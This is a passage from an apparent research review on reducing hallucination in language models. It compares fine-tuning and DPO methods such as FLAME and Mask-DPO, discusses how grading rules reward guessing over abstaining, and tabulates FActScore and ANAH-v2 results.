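If this explanation is right, training on expert-quality biographies could make a model less accurate. The biographies contain details that the model doesn't know, so it learns to supply that much detail about anyone. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found something close to this. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies of 500 people with and without retrieved documents, trained it on the results and tested it on 183 others:

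| | FActScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained model with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies with documents preferred to those without | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

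The preferred biographies in the last row were more accurate on average than anything the model could write alone, but training on them led to almost 50% more errors than fine-tuning on the same kind of text.

Gu and colleagues got a similar result with Mask-DPO. When they added a reference document to the prompt for the preferred answers only, the model's score on ANAH-v2 fell from 49.19% before training to 39.43% after. The tuned model wrote nearly twice as many correct sentences as the original (877 against 461) but almost three times as many wrong ones (1,347 against 476). The score rose to 77.53% when both answers in each pair were sampled from the original model without the document, and to 59.43% when they were sampled from a different model, InternLM2-7B.

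Gu and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the two prompts is the cause, since the policy can learn differences between the answers that are unrelated to accuracy. Unfamiliar details would explain the result equally well, and the large rise in both kinds of sentence is consistent with this. Neither study separates these explanations. One way to do so is to write both answers with the document and then rank them by accuracy.

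In Lin and colleagues' test, letting the pretrained model read retrieved documents while writing added 16 points, far more than any of the tuning did. The gain disappeared when the model had to write without the documents. None of the tuned models in either study could search, so these results are little evidence of how tuning would affect a model that can search when it answers.

### FLAME's recipe

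Ordinary training of a chat model can also introduce unfamiliar facts, because people write many of the example answers, and it tends to reward length. Lin and colleagues measured both effects in Llama-2-70B. Fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers nearly doubled the errors per biography. Ordinary DPO, with the model itself judging how well each answer followed the instruction, then made biographies 22% longer and added another eight errors.

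FLAME changes both stages:

1. A model decides whether each instruction calls for facts. A request for a brief history of coffee does, while a request for a story about a pig on the moon doesn't.
2. For factual instructions, fine-tuning uses ten answers sampled from the pretrained model, prompted with five similar examples by people. Other instructions keep their human answers.
3. DPO uses ordinary preference pairs for all instructions. For factual ones it adds a second set, in which the preferred answer has the highest share of claims that retrieved evidence supports and the rejected answer has the lowest. The researchers discard a pair from this second set if its answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

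The table gives the results on biographies, and the share of 805 AlpacaEval comparisons that each model won against the model with ordinary DPO:

| Llama-2-70B | FActScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five example biographies | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | |
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Then ordinary DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
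| Then factuality pairs only, instead of ordinary DPO | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training only on factuality pairs improved instruction following over fine-tuning alone, but by much less than ordinary DPO did. FLAME practically tied with ordinary DPO in win rate, so it kept the full gain. It also made 19% fewer errors than ordinary DPO and stated slightly more correct facts. The pattern was the same on two other sets of factual instructions. More than half of the improvement in FActScore came from the change to the fine-tuning stage.

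Caution alone doesn't explain the extra correct facts, but the examples do show caution on obscure subjects. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model tuned with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME's model wrote a shorter one. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, all versions wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

FLAME recovered only about half of the precision lost in ordinary training. The pretrained model given five examples was still the most precise, although its biographies contained about half as many claims.

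### Transfer to other tasks

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tuned two Llama chat models on about 2,700 pairs of celebrity biographies each, using DPO and four related algorithms. They tested the models on 44 more biographies and, to see whether the tuning helped beyond biographies, on three other tasks: open-ended requests from FAVA's test data, short factual questions, and questions with a false premise. One false-premise question asks why Albert Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he received the 1921 prize.

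These are the results for DPO, with and without a remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose. The first two columns are FActScores and the others are accuracies:

| | Biographies | Open-ended | False premise | Short facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before tuning | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| DPO | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| DPO with atomic preferences | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3-8B before tuning | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
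| DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| DPO with atomic preferences | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |

Long answers improved by only two or three points outside biographies, and short factual answers got worse. Yuan and colleagues reported a largest loss of 8.47 points. That figure understates the problem because it matches the drop in Llama-3's average across all four tests, including biographies, after tuning with an algorithm called RSO. The same model's accuracy on false-premise questions fell by 35.6 points, from 82.9% to 47.3%.

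They considered two causes. In "over-alignment", the model picks up irrelevant habits from the training data and applies them elsewhere. In "under-alignment", tuning hardly changes the model's behaviour on other tasks. To decide between the two, they fed the tuned model's answers back to the original model, one token at a time, and counted the tokens that the original model ranked lower than the tuned model did. Such tokens were about three times as common in biographies as in the open-ended answers, so they concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

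That conclusion is reasonable for the open-ended answers, whose scores barely moved, but it can't explain the loss on false-premise questions. A 36-point fall in accuracy is clearly a change in behaviour. Yuan and colleagues also ran the token analysis on Llama-2, which got better at those questions. Llama-3 may have learned from the biographies to give a confident account of whatever a prompt mentions, which would be over-alignment.

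Their remedy is to add preferences about single facts. ChatGPT extracts atomic claims from the biographies, and the model judges each claim true or false several times. When the model is right only some of the time, the researchers pair a correct verdict with an incorrect one. These facts resemble the "maybe known" facts that worked best for Gekhman and colleagues. Adding about 2,000 such pairs raised the average score with every algorithm on both models, by 3.45 points overall according to the paper.

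However, the benefit for long answers is doubtful. With all five algorithms, FActScores on the open-ended requests rose for Llama-2 but fell for Llama-3. Much of Llama-3's higher average came from false-premise questions, perhaps because the added pairs gave it practice at calling statements false.

### More topics or more questions

Yuan and colleagues found that adding more biography pairs soon stopped helping and even lowered accuracy on short questions. Gu and colleagues trained on far more varied questions and saw steady gains. They also varied the number of topics and the number of questions about each one:

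| Topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | ANAH-v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 3 | 2,682 | 65.0% |
| 2,682 | 1 | 2,682 | 69.0% |
| 1,788 | 3 | 5,364 | 71.6% |
| 2,682 | 2 | 5,364 | 73.0% |
| 2,682 | 3 | 8,046 | 77.5% |

Spreading the same number of questions over more topics added 4.0 points in the smaller comparison and 1.5 in the larger one, so a developer with a fixed budget would do better to cover more topics. The two studies don't conflict, because Gu and colleagues' main test used similar questions on new topics, while Yuan and colleagues changed the task itself.

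Gu and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why tuning on some topics helps with others. They picture a model's knowledge as a graph in which each topic is a node and related topics are close together. In their account, a hallucination occurs when an answer about one topic mistakenly uses facts about a neighbouring one, as when the reply about the Great Fire credits Wren's cathedral to Inigo Jones. Tuning on a topic makes such mistakes less likely, and because the relation works in both directions, it also helps with neighbouring topics.

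They tested this by dividing the training topics into a half nearer the test topics and a half further away. When they measured distance with Llama-3.1-8B's internal representations, tuning that model on the near half gave 73.4% and tuning it on the far half gave 68.9%. Two random halves gave 70.6% and 71.1%. When they used distances from other models, the near and far halves differed by less than a point, which suggests that the relevant similarity is specific to the model. InternLM2-7B showed a similar but smaller effect. The results support the idea that tuning spreads to similar topics, but any account in which training helps most on similar material would predict them, whether or not it involves a graph.

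A second experiment was meant to show that tuning had changed the model's knowledge and not just its habits. For each question, ANAH-v2 picked the best of up to 256 answers. If tuning only made good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. The original model's score rose from 47.8% to 81.0%, while the tuned model's rose from 70.7% to 94.1%. Gu and colleagues stress that the gap never closed, but it did shrink from 23 points to 13. The result doesn't establish a change in knowledge, because a model that had learned to leave out doubtful sentences, or learned what ANAH-v2 scores highly, would also keep a lead in this test. A better test would count the correct facts that the tuned model states and the original never produces in 256 attempts.

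The same doubt applies to the topic experiment, because only ANAH-v2 scored it. Training on more topics may also have taught the policy to score well on that detector across more subjects.

### Grading that never rewards "I don't know"

Caution might be a fault or what a developer wants, depending on how answers are graded. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Adding a few hallucination tests to the usual benchmarks won't remove that incentive.

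They propose changing the main benchmarks instead. Each question would state a confidence target $t$, with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

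An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how much the scoring rule matters. They replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The tuned model then attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary version attempted them all and got 43.0% right. As shares of all questions, the results with early stopping are:

| | Right | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score with a 50% target |
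|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 43.0 | −14.0 |
| May abstain | 36.3% | 22.4% | 36.3 | +13.9 |

The usual grading ranks the model with far more errors first.

Training rewards have the same effect. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The policy guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but learned to abstain on them when abstaining scored 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

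Hallucination has causes other than grading. In the experiments with unfamiliar facts, the training examples increased errors even though no benchmark rewarded guessing. Confidence targets help only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models confidently repeat common misconceptions, so a wrong answer need not be a guess. Kalai and colleagues themselves reproduce a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and note that later training can weaken calibration.

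### Abstaining within a long answer

Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, so their theory formally covers long answers. But when a model is asked for a biography and knows most of the details, it is usually more useful to decide whether to include each claim than to reply "I don't know."

Ordinary preference training often rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks do this, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* extends their argument to reward models that favour detail. FLAME's comparison shows the effect, with ordinary DPO adding 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 errors per biography. Factuality rewards instead encourage models to leave out uncertain claims, which is why some recent methods add rubrics that check for missing content. Kalai and colleagues' explanation therefore fits general chat training much better than it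 fits a model already tuned for factual precision.

A confidence target for each claim would avoid both extremes, and Kang and colleagues in effect tried one. They gave +2 for each correct claim in a long answer and −3 for each incorrect one, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. This threshold stays at 60% as the rest of the answer becomes more accurate, whereas the threshold under a precision reward rises.

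FActScore was too slow to provide these rewards during training, so they trained reward models to predict them. A reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar facts, and overestimates do the most damage because they teach the policy to invent. A standard reward model learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which may contain correct facts that Llama-2-7B doesn't know, and it gave unfamiliar answers far too much credit. A "conservative" one learned from Llama-2-7B's own answers. Since those were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, it learned to give such answers low scores. The table shows the average share of facts that were true:

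| | Supervised fine-tuning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

With the conservative reward model, the policy stated at least as many true facts as the supervised fine-tuned model and far fewer false ones, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Its caution was therefore selective, at least as measured by FActScore, which also supplied the training labels. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the supervised model invented a yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

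Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest model, used in FLAME, was a 2023 model with 70 billion. Work on abstention in 2026 still includes many small models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), for example, studies ten with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models know more facts, so fewer training examples should be unfamiliar to them, but that doesn't show how they would treat the remaining unfamiliar ones.

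Leaving out a doubtful claim also hides the doubt. A reader of a short biography can't tell whether little is known about the person or the model left out what it was unsure of. Kalai and colleagues mention that a model can also express uncertainty by giving a less specific answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of an exact birthday. A claim-by-claim score would give the vague and exact answers the same credit if they were right, so a model could score higher by being vague even when it could have given the date.
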